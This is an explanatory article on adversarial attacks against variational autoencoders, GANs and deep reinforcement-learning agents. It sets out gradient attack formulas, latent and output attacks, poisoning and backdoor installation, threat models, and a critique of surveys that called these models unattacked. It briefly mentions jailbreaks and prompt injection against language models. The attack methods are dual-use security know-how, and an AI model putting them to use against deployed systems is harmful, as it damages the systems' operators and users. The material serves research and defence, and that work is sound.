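# Adversarial attacks on GANs, variational autoencoders and deep reinforcement learning

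## What are VAEs, GANs and deep reinforcement learning, and where can each be attacked?

An adversarial attack deliberately manipulates a machine-learning model, or the data that reaches it, so that the model behaves wrongly or as the attacker chooses. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a guide to terms by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, researchers demonstrated such attacks on spam filters in 2004 and on deep networks that classify images about a decade later. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. A variational autoencoder (VAE) instead compresses an input to a short code and rebuilds the input from it. A generative adversarial network (GAN) produces new samples, such as photographs of faces that belong to nobody. A deep reinforcement-learning agent takes a series of actions in a game, a simulator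 or the physical world. A 2019 survey described GANs and VAEs as not yet attacked, and a 2021 survey described all three that way. The basic attack methods carry over from classifiers with little change, but the quantity that the attacker tries to raise or lower is different, and so are the places where an attacker can interfere.

### An adversarial example for a classifier

A classifier is a function with adjustable weights $\theta$ that takes an input $x$, say the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a label. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is high when the model gives the true label $y$ little probability. An attacker leaves the weights as they are and adjusts the photograph instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's problem as a maximisation over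 a set of allowed changes. If the allowed changes $\delta$ are all those no larger than $\varepsilon$, it reads

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any one pixel, so the attacker may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm measures the straight-line length of the whole change, so the attacker may concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many. If $x + \delta$ gets a wrong label, it is an adversarial example. An untargeted attacker seeks any wrong label and raises the loss for $y$, while a targeted attacker seeks a particular label $t$ and lowers the loss for $t$.

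The cheapest attempt at the maximisation is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as the pixel's value increases. Backpropagation computes this gradient, as it does the derivatives for the weights during training. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear around $x$, no other change within the $\ell_\infty$ budget could raise it more.

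The same paper used linearity to explain why such small changes matter. Take a model that computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of $n$ inputs, where the weights have average magnitude $m$. The change $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even when the limit on each input's change stays fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and $m = 0.01$, the sum moves by about 15, although no value changes by more than a hundredth of its range.

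Real networks are only roughly linear, so one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the input to the budget if a step moves it outside. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the attacker steps along the gradient scaled to unit length instead of using its sign. The search usually starts from a random point inside the budget. It can end in a local maximum, so a harmful change may exist even if a run fails to find one. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better maxima than PGD does.

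Adversarial training uses the same formula for defence. The developer attacks each training example, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the attacked version. Training therefore minimises, over $\theta$, the maximum loss the attacker can cause.

PGD does not require a label. The attacker needs a quantity to raise or lower and a way to find out how it changes when they alter something they control.

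### Variational autoencoders

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the VAE as two networks trained together. The encoder maps an input $x$ to a distribution over codes, $q_\phi(z|x)$, usually a Gaussian with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate. The model then draws a latent code $z$, a vector much shorter than the input, from that distribution:

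$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The decoder maps $z$ back to a distribution over inputs, $p_\theta(x|z)$, and so to a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Writing the draw this way confines the randomness to $\xi$, outside both networks, and lets derivatives pass from the reconstruction through the code to the encoder. Kingma and Welling needed this for training. It also gives an attacker a differentiable path from the pixels of the input to the pixels of the output.

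Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The left-hand term rewards good reconstruction. It is high when the decoder, given codes drawn for $x$, assigns $x$ a high probability. The right-hand term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from a fixed prior $p(z)$, normally a standard Gaussian. For Gaussians it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log\sigma_j^2)$, which is zero only when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. Reconstruction alone would favour a narrow, separate patch of code space for each input, while the KL term widens the patches and draws them towards the centre, where they overlap. Because of this overlap, decoding a code drawn from the prior can produce a plausible new image. The whole expression is a lower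 bound on $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model gives to the input.

A VAE can therefore compress, remove noise or generate. *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a hypothetical attack on compression, in which a sender and a receiver share a VAE and exchange only latent codes to save bandwidth. The attacker has a copy of the VAE but cannot interfere with the traffic, so they give the sender a picture of a kitten with a small perturbation in it. The sender sees a kitten and encodes the picture, but the receiver decodes something else, such as a request for money. The attacker can target the latent code, making it resemble the code of a chosen picture (a latent attack), or target the final reconstruction (an output attack).

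### Generative adversarial networks

The word "adversarial" in the name of the GAN does not refer to an attacker. It refers to a training method that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed, in which two networks compete. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random noise $z$ (its latent code) into a sample. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample and returns the probability that it came from the real data. Goodfellow and his co-authors compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. Formally, the networks play a minimax game:

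$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The discriminator gains by giving real data a high probability and generated samples a low one, and the generator gains by spoiling the second judgement. Training alternates between them. In practice the generator usually maximises $\log D(G(z))$ instead, because the gradient of the original expression is weak early on, when the discriminator rejects every sample with confidence. For a fixed generator the best possible discriminator is

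$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)},$$

where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated samples. If the generator ever matched the data exactly, this would be ½ everywhere and the discriminator could only guess.

After training, the user typically keeps the generator and discards the discriminator. The generator's only input is noise drawn by the user's own computer, so an attacker cannot perturb an input image as they would with a classifier. A conditional GAN's generator takes a further input $c$, which in many applications is an image, such as a sketch to turn into a photograph, a blurred picture to sharpen, or a face to give another hair colour. An attacker can perturb $c$ exactly as they would perturb a classifier's input. The discriminator evaluates each image together with $c$, so $D(x)$ becomes $D(c, x)$ and $G(z)$ becomes $G(c, z)$ in the formula above.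 Kos and colleagues attacked a hybrid, the VAE-GAN, in which an encoder and decoder train with a discriminator as an extra test of realism. Because it has an encoder, an attacker can treat it like a VAE.

### Deep reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment and learns from a reward, without being given correct outputs. The formulation in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suits the study of attacks because it separates states from observations. At each step, the agent receives an observation $x$ of the environment's state $s$, which may be partial or noisy, and picks an action $a$. The environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s'|s,a)$, and the agent collects a reward $R(s,a,s')$. In a video game, the state is everything in the console's memory, the observation is the picture on the screen, and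 the reward might be the points scored.

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards over time with later ones discounted:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. The rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes is its policy, $\pi(a|x)$. The Q-value of an action measures its worth in the long run:

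$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\; a_0 = a,\; \text{then follow } \pi\Big].$$

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for these functions. Some agents, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), estimate the Q-value of every available action and take the action with the highest value. Others train a network that outputs the policy directly. In both kinds, the network that maps the observation to Q-values or a policy is normally differentiable, so an attacker can use the gradient sign method and PGD on the observation without changing either method.

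### What an attacker can touch

| Attack point | VAE | GAN | Deep reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input during use | The image that enters the encoder | The image that enters a conditional GAN; a plain GAN has none | The agent's observation |
| Latent code | The code in storage or transit | The noise vector, where a user may supply it | Usually none |
| Training data | Training images | Training images or pairs of images | Recorded experience |
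| Reward | None | None | The reward signal during training |
| Weights | The model file | The model file | The model file |
| Surroundings | None | None | The environment, the executed action, other agents |

Poisoning means changing training data or rewards to damage or steer the resulting model. It can be used to install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. An attacker who can edit the weights may install a backdoor without changing the data. That may be the more practical route for generative models, which people often download ready-made.

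The last column has the most entries, and researchers classify them differently. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts attacks by their target (state, action, reward or model) and places most of them under the state, including manipulation of the observation, the environment and the training data. These three require quite different capabilities from an attacker. Tampering with a camera feed changes only the agent's observation, while moving an obstacle in the road changes the state itself. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) studies attacks that change the state itself, and limits them to static changes that could have arisen in the original environment. Such changes also occur by accident, when the training simulator differs from the environment where the agent is used.

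A deep reinforcement learning agent can also be attacked through other agents in its environment, a route with no parallel in image classification. An attacker who controls an opponent in a game can train it to make one particular agent fail, using only moves the rules allow. The opponent's learned behavior is called an adversarial policy, and the attack requires no access to the victim's sensors, rewards or weights. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this as one of four routes, alongside poisoned environments, perturbed states and inserted actions. The attacker's agent need not be an opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers open environments, such as roads, where anyone may add agents that take no part in the victim's task.

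### What counts as success

Checking an attack on a classifier only requires comparing the model's output, such as "toaster", with the true label, such as "cat". The glossary in Vassilev and colleagues' guide defines adversarial examples more broadly, to include inputs that cause "misclassification or misbehavior". For VAEs, GANs and deep reinforcement learning, the relevant term is "misbehavior", which needs a separate definition for each.

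A VAE's reconstructed pictures are always slightly wrong, even without an attack, so an error alone doesn't show that an attack succeeded. Kos and colleagues count an attack as successful if an "oracle", a reliable judge of what a picture shows, assigns the reconstruction to the class the attacker wanted. They also assume that the VAE reconstructs ordinary inputs in the right class, since otherwise a wrong class might not be due to the attack. In practice the judge is another classifier, or the attacker looking at the results, so the measured success rate depends partly on the judge. For example, a forger might want the same digit in somebody else's handwriting, and a classifier that only identifies digits would count that attack as a failure. Measuring the distance between pictures avoids the need for classes, but an output can be close to the target pixel by pixel and still look like a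 blur.

Success is even harder to define for an attack on a plain GAN, because no output is the correct one for a given noise vector. It has to mean something like producing an implausible sample, forbidden content, or an output the attacker chose in advance. An attack on a conditional GAN is most naturally judged by comparing the output with the one for the clean input, to see how much the image changed or whether the intended edit failed. But a discriminator kept to tell real images from generated ones is a classifier with two labels, so the ordinary definition for classifiers applies.

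In many tasks, a reinforcement-learning agent chooses among discrete actions, much as a classifier chooses among labels, but changing its action may do no harm because two actions may be equally good. If an attack makes the agent take $a'$ instead of $a$ in state $s$, and the agent then follows its usual policy $\pi$, the expected loss of return is the difference in Q-values, $Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a')$. This loss may be close to zero on an empty road but most of the return at a junction. Errors also accumulate, because a bad action leads to states that the agent may never have met in training. Researchers therefore usually measure the fall in total return, and the attacker in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* tries to make the discounted return as low as possible. An attacker may instead want to drive the agent to a particular place, for example, and then the return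 may hardly reflect the damage. The attack budget also depends on the number of time steps attacked, because an attacker who may perturb every observation has far more power than one who may perturb five of them at the same $\varepsilon$.

### What the attacker knows, and what a defence can prove

A threat model states these conditions in advance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says it should cover the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without a threat model no experiment could refute the claim that a defence works. Figures obtained under different threat models can't be compared, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out for robots and other embodied systems. For example, the success rate of a targeted backdoor measures a different risk from the loss of performance caused by a sticker on an object.

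Researchers most often vary how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks them and often works by sending queries and studying the outputs. The attacker can estimate gradients by changing the input slightly and observing how the output changes. This should be easier with a VAE or a conditional GAN, which returns a whole image, than with a classifier that returns only a label. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, attacks it with full access, and tries the result on the target. This often works because models that learn the same task tend to share weaknesses.

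An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, argue that no standard program can produce such attacks, since each defence calls for its own loss function. Reusing an attack that broke an earlier defence does not count as adaptive. Even many failed attacks do not prove that a defence is robust, although one successful attack is enough to refute the claim.

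When a failed attack makes a model look more robust than it is, the cause is most often gradient masking, in which the attacker's gradients are uninformative although harmful inputs still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced it to operations that have no useful derivative, randomness in the model, and computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Attackers can work around each of these. If a preprocessing step has no useful derivative but barely changes the image, the attacker can run the model with the step in place and compute the gradient as if it were absent. The attacker can handle randomness by averaging the gradient over many draws. A VAE that samples its code is random by design, so testing it with a single draw of $\xi$ can make it look more robust than it is.

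Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that something is wrong with the test: one big step beats many small ones, black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. The attack's success rate should rise with the perturbation budget and reach 100 per cent when the budget is unlimited. This last check also applies to a VAE that reconstructs ordinary images well, because an attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the input with the target image.

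Certified robustness does away with the attacker. It is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget can cause more than a stated harm. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a proof that works for any classifier. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and return the most frequent label. If the top label has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up $p_B$, then no change with $\ell_2$ norm below

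$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$ the radius is about 0.64. For scale, a change of norm 1 could shift a thousand pixels by 8 levels out of 255. The probabilities come from sampling, so the certificate holds with a chosen high confidence rather than with certainty, and it covers the noisy voting procedure, not the original network.

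The proof concerns a label that stays constant, so the other architectures need a different definition of "stated harm". A certificate for a VAE might limit how much the reconstruction can change, and one for an agent might give a lower bound on its return.

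## Is it true that these models had not been attacked?

The claim was false in the general form it took in 2021, because researchers had attacked VAEs by 2016 and deep reinforcement-learning agents by 2017. The 2019 survey made a narrower claim about text-generating GANs and VAEs, which may have been correct. The 2021 survey cited it but left out the restriction to text and added deep reinforcement learning.

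### How the claim changed

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) reviews attacks on networks that classify, translate, summarise or answer questions about text. Near the end, it gives GANs and VAEs as examples of architectures that nobody had attacked yet, and notes that in language processing these models generate text. The scope of this claim is clearer in an earlier passage, which introduces GANs and VAEs as text generators and adds that "so far no work examines their robustness using adversarial examples".

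They probably did not mean all GANs and VAEs, because they took their survey's threat model from *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey by Yuan, He and colleagues with a section on attacks against VAEs that reconstruct images.

*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) covers a different field, attacks on programs that detect malicious software. A section on future research cites Zhang and colleagues for a list of networks that attackers had not yet compromised. The list contains deep reinforcement learning, as well as GANs and VAEs, with no mention of text. The 2025 journal version, *Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*, keeps the passage almost word for word, although its references run to 2024.

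Aryal and colleagues seem to have adapted the passage from Zhang's rather than done a new search. After their remark about GANs and VAEs, Zhang and colleagues gave another example, the differentiable neural computer, a network with a separate memory that it can read and write. They knew of one attack on it. Aryal and colleagues use the same example, and in 2025 they still count one attack.

Deep reinforcement learning, however, did not come from Zhang's list. Zhang and colleagues described attacks on reinforcement-learning models in language processing as limited, but they cited one on dialogue systems. The source that Aryal and colleagues cite for their claim therefore contains a counterexample. Their own table of earlier surveys also includes three that describe attacks on the supposedly unattacked models, including one by Yuan and colleagues and Kumar and Mehta's 2017 *A Survey on Resilient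 Machine Learning*.

Neither of two narrower readings of the claim by Aryal and colleagues seems to fit. They may have been thinking only of malware detectors, a field where GANs and reinforcement-learning agents often serve as tools for disguising malicious files. But the passage contrasts these models with "most of the machine learning algorithms", and a survey of language processing would be an odd source for a claim about malware. If they meant only criminals when they wrote of attackers, the single attack on the differentiable neural computer should not count either, because it was a research experiment.

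### The first attacks

Tabacof and others carried out latent attacks on autoencoders and VAEs in 2016, using pictures of handwritten digits and house numbers. Kos and colleagues added two further methods in 2017 and extended the experiments to the VAE-GAN and to photographs of celebrities.

In the same year, Huang and others applied the fast gradient sign method to the screen images that agents received while playing four Atari games. The agents were trained with three different algorithms, including DQN, and Yuan and colleagues report that both white-box and black-box attacks succeeded. Behzadan and Munir also published an attack on reinforcement learning in 2017. Chen and colleagues (*Cybersecurity*, 2019) credit Huang and others with the discovery, while *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cites both papers. Whichever came first, both appeared about two years before Zhang's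 survey and four before Aryal's.

| Year | Attack by | Target | Surveys and reviews that mention it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Tabacof and others | Autoencoder, VAE | Yuan and colleagues |
| 2017 | Kos and colleagues | VAE, VAE-GAN | Kumar and Mehta; Yuan and colleagues |
| 2017 | Huang and others | Deep reinforcement-learning agents | Yuan and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* |
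| 2017 | Behzadan and Munir | Reinforcement-learning agent | *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* |

Kumar and Mehta probably belong in the row for Huang as well, although their citation is wrong too. They describe an attack on reinforcement-learning policies in terms that fit Huang's paper, but they attribute it to Papernot and others and cite a paper on how adversarial examples transfer between models. Papernot co-authored both papers, which may explain the mistake.

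There is less early evidence of attacks on GANs. Kos and colleagues attacked the VAE-GAN through its encoder, so we can learn little about plain GANs from their result. By the end of 2021, there was enough work on attacking GANs and VAEs for Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021) to survey it in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, which appeared about a month after Aryal's survey. They cite one attack that makes a model built to generate human portraits produce pictures of shoes. The general claim was therefore wrong for all three kinds of model when Aryal and colleagues made it.

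Zhang's claim about text holds up better. The VAE attacks of 2016 and 2017 all used images, and their method does not transfer directly to text, because an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel. But "no work" here means no work that met the survey's selection criteria. Zhang and colleagues drew mainly on leading conferences. They chose preprints for quality and novelty, and generally required more than five citations for those over a year old. They could have missed or excluded an obscure attack on a text VAE.

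The claim also depends on how one classifies the models. Zhang and colleagues describe VHRED, a dialogue model that samples a latent code before generating a reply and is trained on a lower bound much like the VAE's. They class it as a sequence-to-sequence model, which turns one sequence of words into another, and they report several attacks on models of that class. Anyone who counts VHRED as a text VAE would have to check whether any of those attacks used it. The claim describes the literature of early 2019, so it is not evidence that text GANs and VAEs remain unattacked.

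### Fewer attacks than on classifiers

A much safer claim is that researchers have attacked these models less than they have attacked classifiers. The evidence for this is mostly specialists' impressions of their own literature. Yuan and colleagues devoted most of their survey to image classification because, they wrote, most adversarial examples target computer-vision models. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* covers only one task, partly because "most publications target this task".

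Sun and colleagues come closest to a count. They looked specifically for attacks on GANs and VAEs and list 16 papers:

| Aim of the attack | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Corrupt the model through its training (poisoning) | 2 |
| Make a trained model misbehave through its input | 7 |
| Find out whether a given record was in the training data | 6 |
| Copy the model | 1 |

One of the six papers on training records also tries to infer sensitive attributes of the people in the data. The last two rows concern privacy and theft, which leaves nine papers on attacks that make a VAE or GAN behave wrongly. That is a small number for two popular families of model, five years after Tabacof's experiments. Sun and colleagues also knew of no earlier survey devoted to the security and privacy of such models. But they give no count for the "healthy body of literature" on classifiers and similar models, so we can't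 calculate a ratio from their list. The list also combines GANs with VAEs and leaves out deep reinforcement learning, which was outside their subject.

The most recent evidence on whether the gap has closed is indirect. For *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) started from 437 possible sources and ended with a bibliography of 253. They acknowledge that image classification and language processing, where research is most active, largely shaped their taxonomy. This suggests that attention was still uneven in 2026, but it does not show how little any one architecture received. They recorded each paper's threat model, type of attack or defence, kind of data and evaluation metric, but they do not list the architecture under attack, so their records could not be used to compare architectures without further work.

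Tekeste and colleagues mention false observations and poisoned rewards as familiar threats to reinforcement-learning agents, which seems to conflict with a journal article from the previous year that lists such agents as uncompromised. Their survey also shows that some attention has shifted to newer threats to generative AI. It stresses jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker uses carefully written text to bypass a large language model's restrictions. A rise in papers about attacks on "generative models" since 2021 may therefore have little to do with GANs or VAEs.

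Counting papers by keyword would not answer this question, because "adversarial" is part of the GAN's name and many papers that mention both GANs and attacks use the GAN to carry out the attack. A table in Yuan's survey lists 16 examples of attacks on tasks other than plain image classification. Four target a generative model or a reinforcement-learning agent. Another five target malware detectors, and three of those use a GAN or reinforcement learning to disguise the malware. A search for the names of the architectures would return both the attacks on these models and the attacks that use them. A proper comparison would require reading the attack papers and sorting them by target, which neither Sun and colleagues nor Tekeste and colleagues did for classifiers, GANs, VAEs and reinforcement-learning agents together.

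### Attacks outside research

Surveys of research papers are a poor guide to how often anyone attacks these models outside research. The attacks on VAEs and agents that Yuan and colleagues describe are experiments with standard image datasets and Atari games. By 2017, according to Kumar and Mehta, Papernot and others had attacked classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google without access to their weights, and the three classifiers had misclassified between 84 and 96 per cent of the adversarial examples. Neither survey describes a comparable test of a VAE or an agent running on a commercial service.

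Even for classifiers, successful experiments are weak evidence of what criminals do. Aryal and colleagues note in their 2025 version that the malware attacks they reviewed took place in laboratories. Most of these studies assumed unlimited access to the model, convenient datasets and weak classifiers. Malware authors have an obvious motive to evade detectors, so if the published attacks are unrealistic in that field, attacks on a VAE trained on house numbers are even weaker evidence of what happens outside the laboratory.

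Incident records would be better evidence, but only if they identified the architecture of the attacked system. Kumar and Mehta mention one well-known incident, in which Microsoft opened its chatbot Tay to the public in 2016 and within 24 hours it was posting racist and sexist messages. They present this as a case of users poisoning a system that learned from them, but they don't say what kind of model Tay was, so the incident can't be counted under any of the three architectures. Some attacks would also go unnoticed, since an agent's operator, for example, may attribute a bad decision to ordinary error. None of these surveys counts incidents involving GANs, VAEs or deep reinforcement-learning agents, and without such a count the claim that these attacks are rare in practice is a guess.

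## Can a small change to the input make a VAE reconstruct something else?

Yes, but in most early experiments the change was large enough to see. Two groups developed the basic attacks between 2016 and 2018. They agreed that an attacker can steer a VAE's reconstruction towards a chosen picture, but disagreed about how hard this is and whether attacking the finished output works. Much of the disagreement comes from how each group measured success.

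Most of these attacks are targeted, and the target is a second picture instead of a label. An untargeted attacker only wants a reconstruction that no longer matches the input. Both kinds are white-box attacks that change only the encoder's input, so even a latent attack alters the code indirectly. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) studies an attacker who edits the code directly and only needs to see the decoder's output.

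### How far the code can move

Suppose an encoder computes one coordinate of the latent mean as a weighted sum of 784 pixels (a picture of 28 by 28), and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.05 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) in the worst direction, the effects add up as they do in a linear classifier, and the mean moves by

$$784 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 3.92.$$

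The prior has a standard deviation of 1, so a code that started at 0 ends up almost four standard deviations out, where fewer than one in 10,000 draws from the prior would fall. The decoder has probably had little training on such codes, so its output could be almost anything.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the attacker picked the sign of each pixel's change by coin toss, the typical shift would be $\sqrt{784} \times 0.005 = 0.14$. Kos and colleagues ran a similar control on real models and found that random noise as strong as their adversarial changes made no significant difference to the reconstructions.

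For small input changes, a nonlinear encoder behaves approximately like a linear one whose weights are the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of the code with respect to the pixels. Khan and Storkey (2022) showed in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* that an untargeted attacker limited to a small $\ell_2$ change does best to move the input along the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from such derivatives. If the encoder's standard deviation is constant, that matrix is $J^\top J$, and the eigenvector is the direction in which an input change of a given size moves the latent mean furthest.

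A targeted attacker can't simply use that direction, because every coordinate of the code has to reach a particular value. Suppose 20 coordinates are like the one above, with weight vectors at right angles to one another. Moving one coordinate by 3.92 requires an input change with an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.4. Moving all 20 by that much requires a change $\sqrt{20}$ times as large, about 6.3, or 0.22 per pixel, which anyone would notice.

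### Three losses

Kos and colleagues wrote all their targeted attacks as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lambda \|\delta\|_2 + \mathcal{L}(x + \delta).$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for changing the image, and the optimization determines the size of the change, with no fixed limit. They tried three versions of $\mathcal{L}$, the term that steers the optimization towards the target.

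In the classifier attack, the attacker keeps the VAE's weights fixed and trains a small classifier on its latent codes. $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss for the class the attacker wants, and any existing attack on classifiers can be used. The attack needs labelled examples, and it targets a class of pictures, such as zeros, rather than a single picture.

For an output attack, the attacker reuses the VAE's own training loss. The KL term stays, but the reconstruction term now compares the output for the altered input with the VAE's reconstruction of the target picture $x_t$:

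$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z|x+\delta)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \ell\big(\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x+\delta)),\; \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x_t))\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the reconstruction loss, and enc and dec are the encoder and decoder. The attacker's target is the VAE's reconstruction of $x_t$ rather than $x_t$ itself, so it contains only detail that the VAE can produce. This is the slowest of the three attacks because the decoder has to run at every optimisation step.

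The latent attack stops at the code:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} = \|\mathrm{enc}(x_t) - \mathrm{enc}(x+\delta)\|_2.$$

If the codes match, the decoder must produce the same picture for both, apart from any random sampling. The attacker can also target the average code of many pictures, for instance to get a digit with a certain slant when no single example has it. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, had used a similar loss, but with the KL divergence between the two code distributions, which depends on their standard deviations as well as their means.

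Kos and colleagues also tried an untargeted version of the latent attack, which maximised the distance from the original code. It usually failed to give a reasonable picture, because that distance has no upper limit. In the linear example, each unit of $\ell_2$ change moves the coordinate by up to 2.8, so a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ per unit, as in their targeted attacks on digits, would never stop the optimiser from enlarging the perturbation. Limiting the size of the perturbation removes the problem. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, defined the untargeted attack as the search for the largest change in the code that a perturbation of limited norm can cause.

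### Results on digits, house numbers and faces

Kos and colleagues attacked VAEs and VAE-GANs trained on the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity faces, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels). The codes had 50, 1,024 and 2,048 coordinates respectively. Most of the published results are for the VAE-GAN, which gave sharper reconstructions. The attacks used the mean code without sampling. In a separate check, sampling made little visible difference in most examples.

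To count successes automatically, they ran each altered picture through the model, encoded the reconstruction again and classified this second code. One success rate counts every reconstruction whose class differs from the original's, and a stricter one counts only reconstructions in the target class. Classifying only the first code would overstate the attack's success. In the classifier attack on MNIST, the classifier assigned nearly every altered picture's first code to the target class, yet many of the reconstructions showed another digit. When the target was a 4, no reconstruction counted as a 4, and most looked like a 5. The added classifier can confidently mislabel codes that lie far from any training data, and the decoder can't turn such codes into a plausible digit.

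| Attack | Mean $\ell_2$ change, MNIST | Mean $\ell_2$ change, SVHN | Seconds per 1,000 examples, MNIST | Seconds per 1,000 examples, SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | 3.36 | 1.77 | 277 | 274 |
| VAE loss (output) | 3.68 | 2.36 | 734 | 895 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 2.80 | 236 | 242 |

On MNIST the latent attack needed the smallest change, and with 0 as the target almost every reconstruction was a zero. That change still had a norm of 2.96, which over 784 pixels is about 0.1 per pixel, twice the change in the linear example. The classifier attack's low figure on SVHN is misleading because it measures the size of a change that failed. Kos and his co-authors found no value of $\lambda$ at which the attack worked on that dataset.

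On SVHN, the latent attack turned about 85 of 100 reconstructions into convincing zeros, while the attack on the VAE loss produced about 5 that could pass for zeros. The comparison is not quite fair, since the latent attack made larger changes to the inputs (2.80 against 2.36). Both attacks also used $\lambda = 10$, but their losses measure different things, so the same value may not strike the same balance in both. Some of the latent attack's successes are also doubtful. Of the 12 latent attacks that the paper shows in detail, 11 ended in a zero, but two of the altered inputs already looked like zeros and two more could be read either way.

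On CelebA the order was reversed. Faces have no natural classes, so the researchers compared the pictures by eye. The attack on the VAE loss came closer to the target face with a smaller change to the input (8.98 against 9.78).

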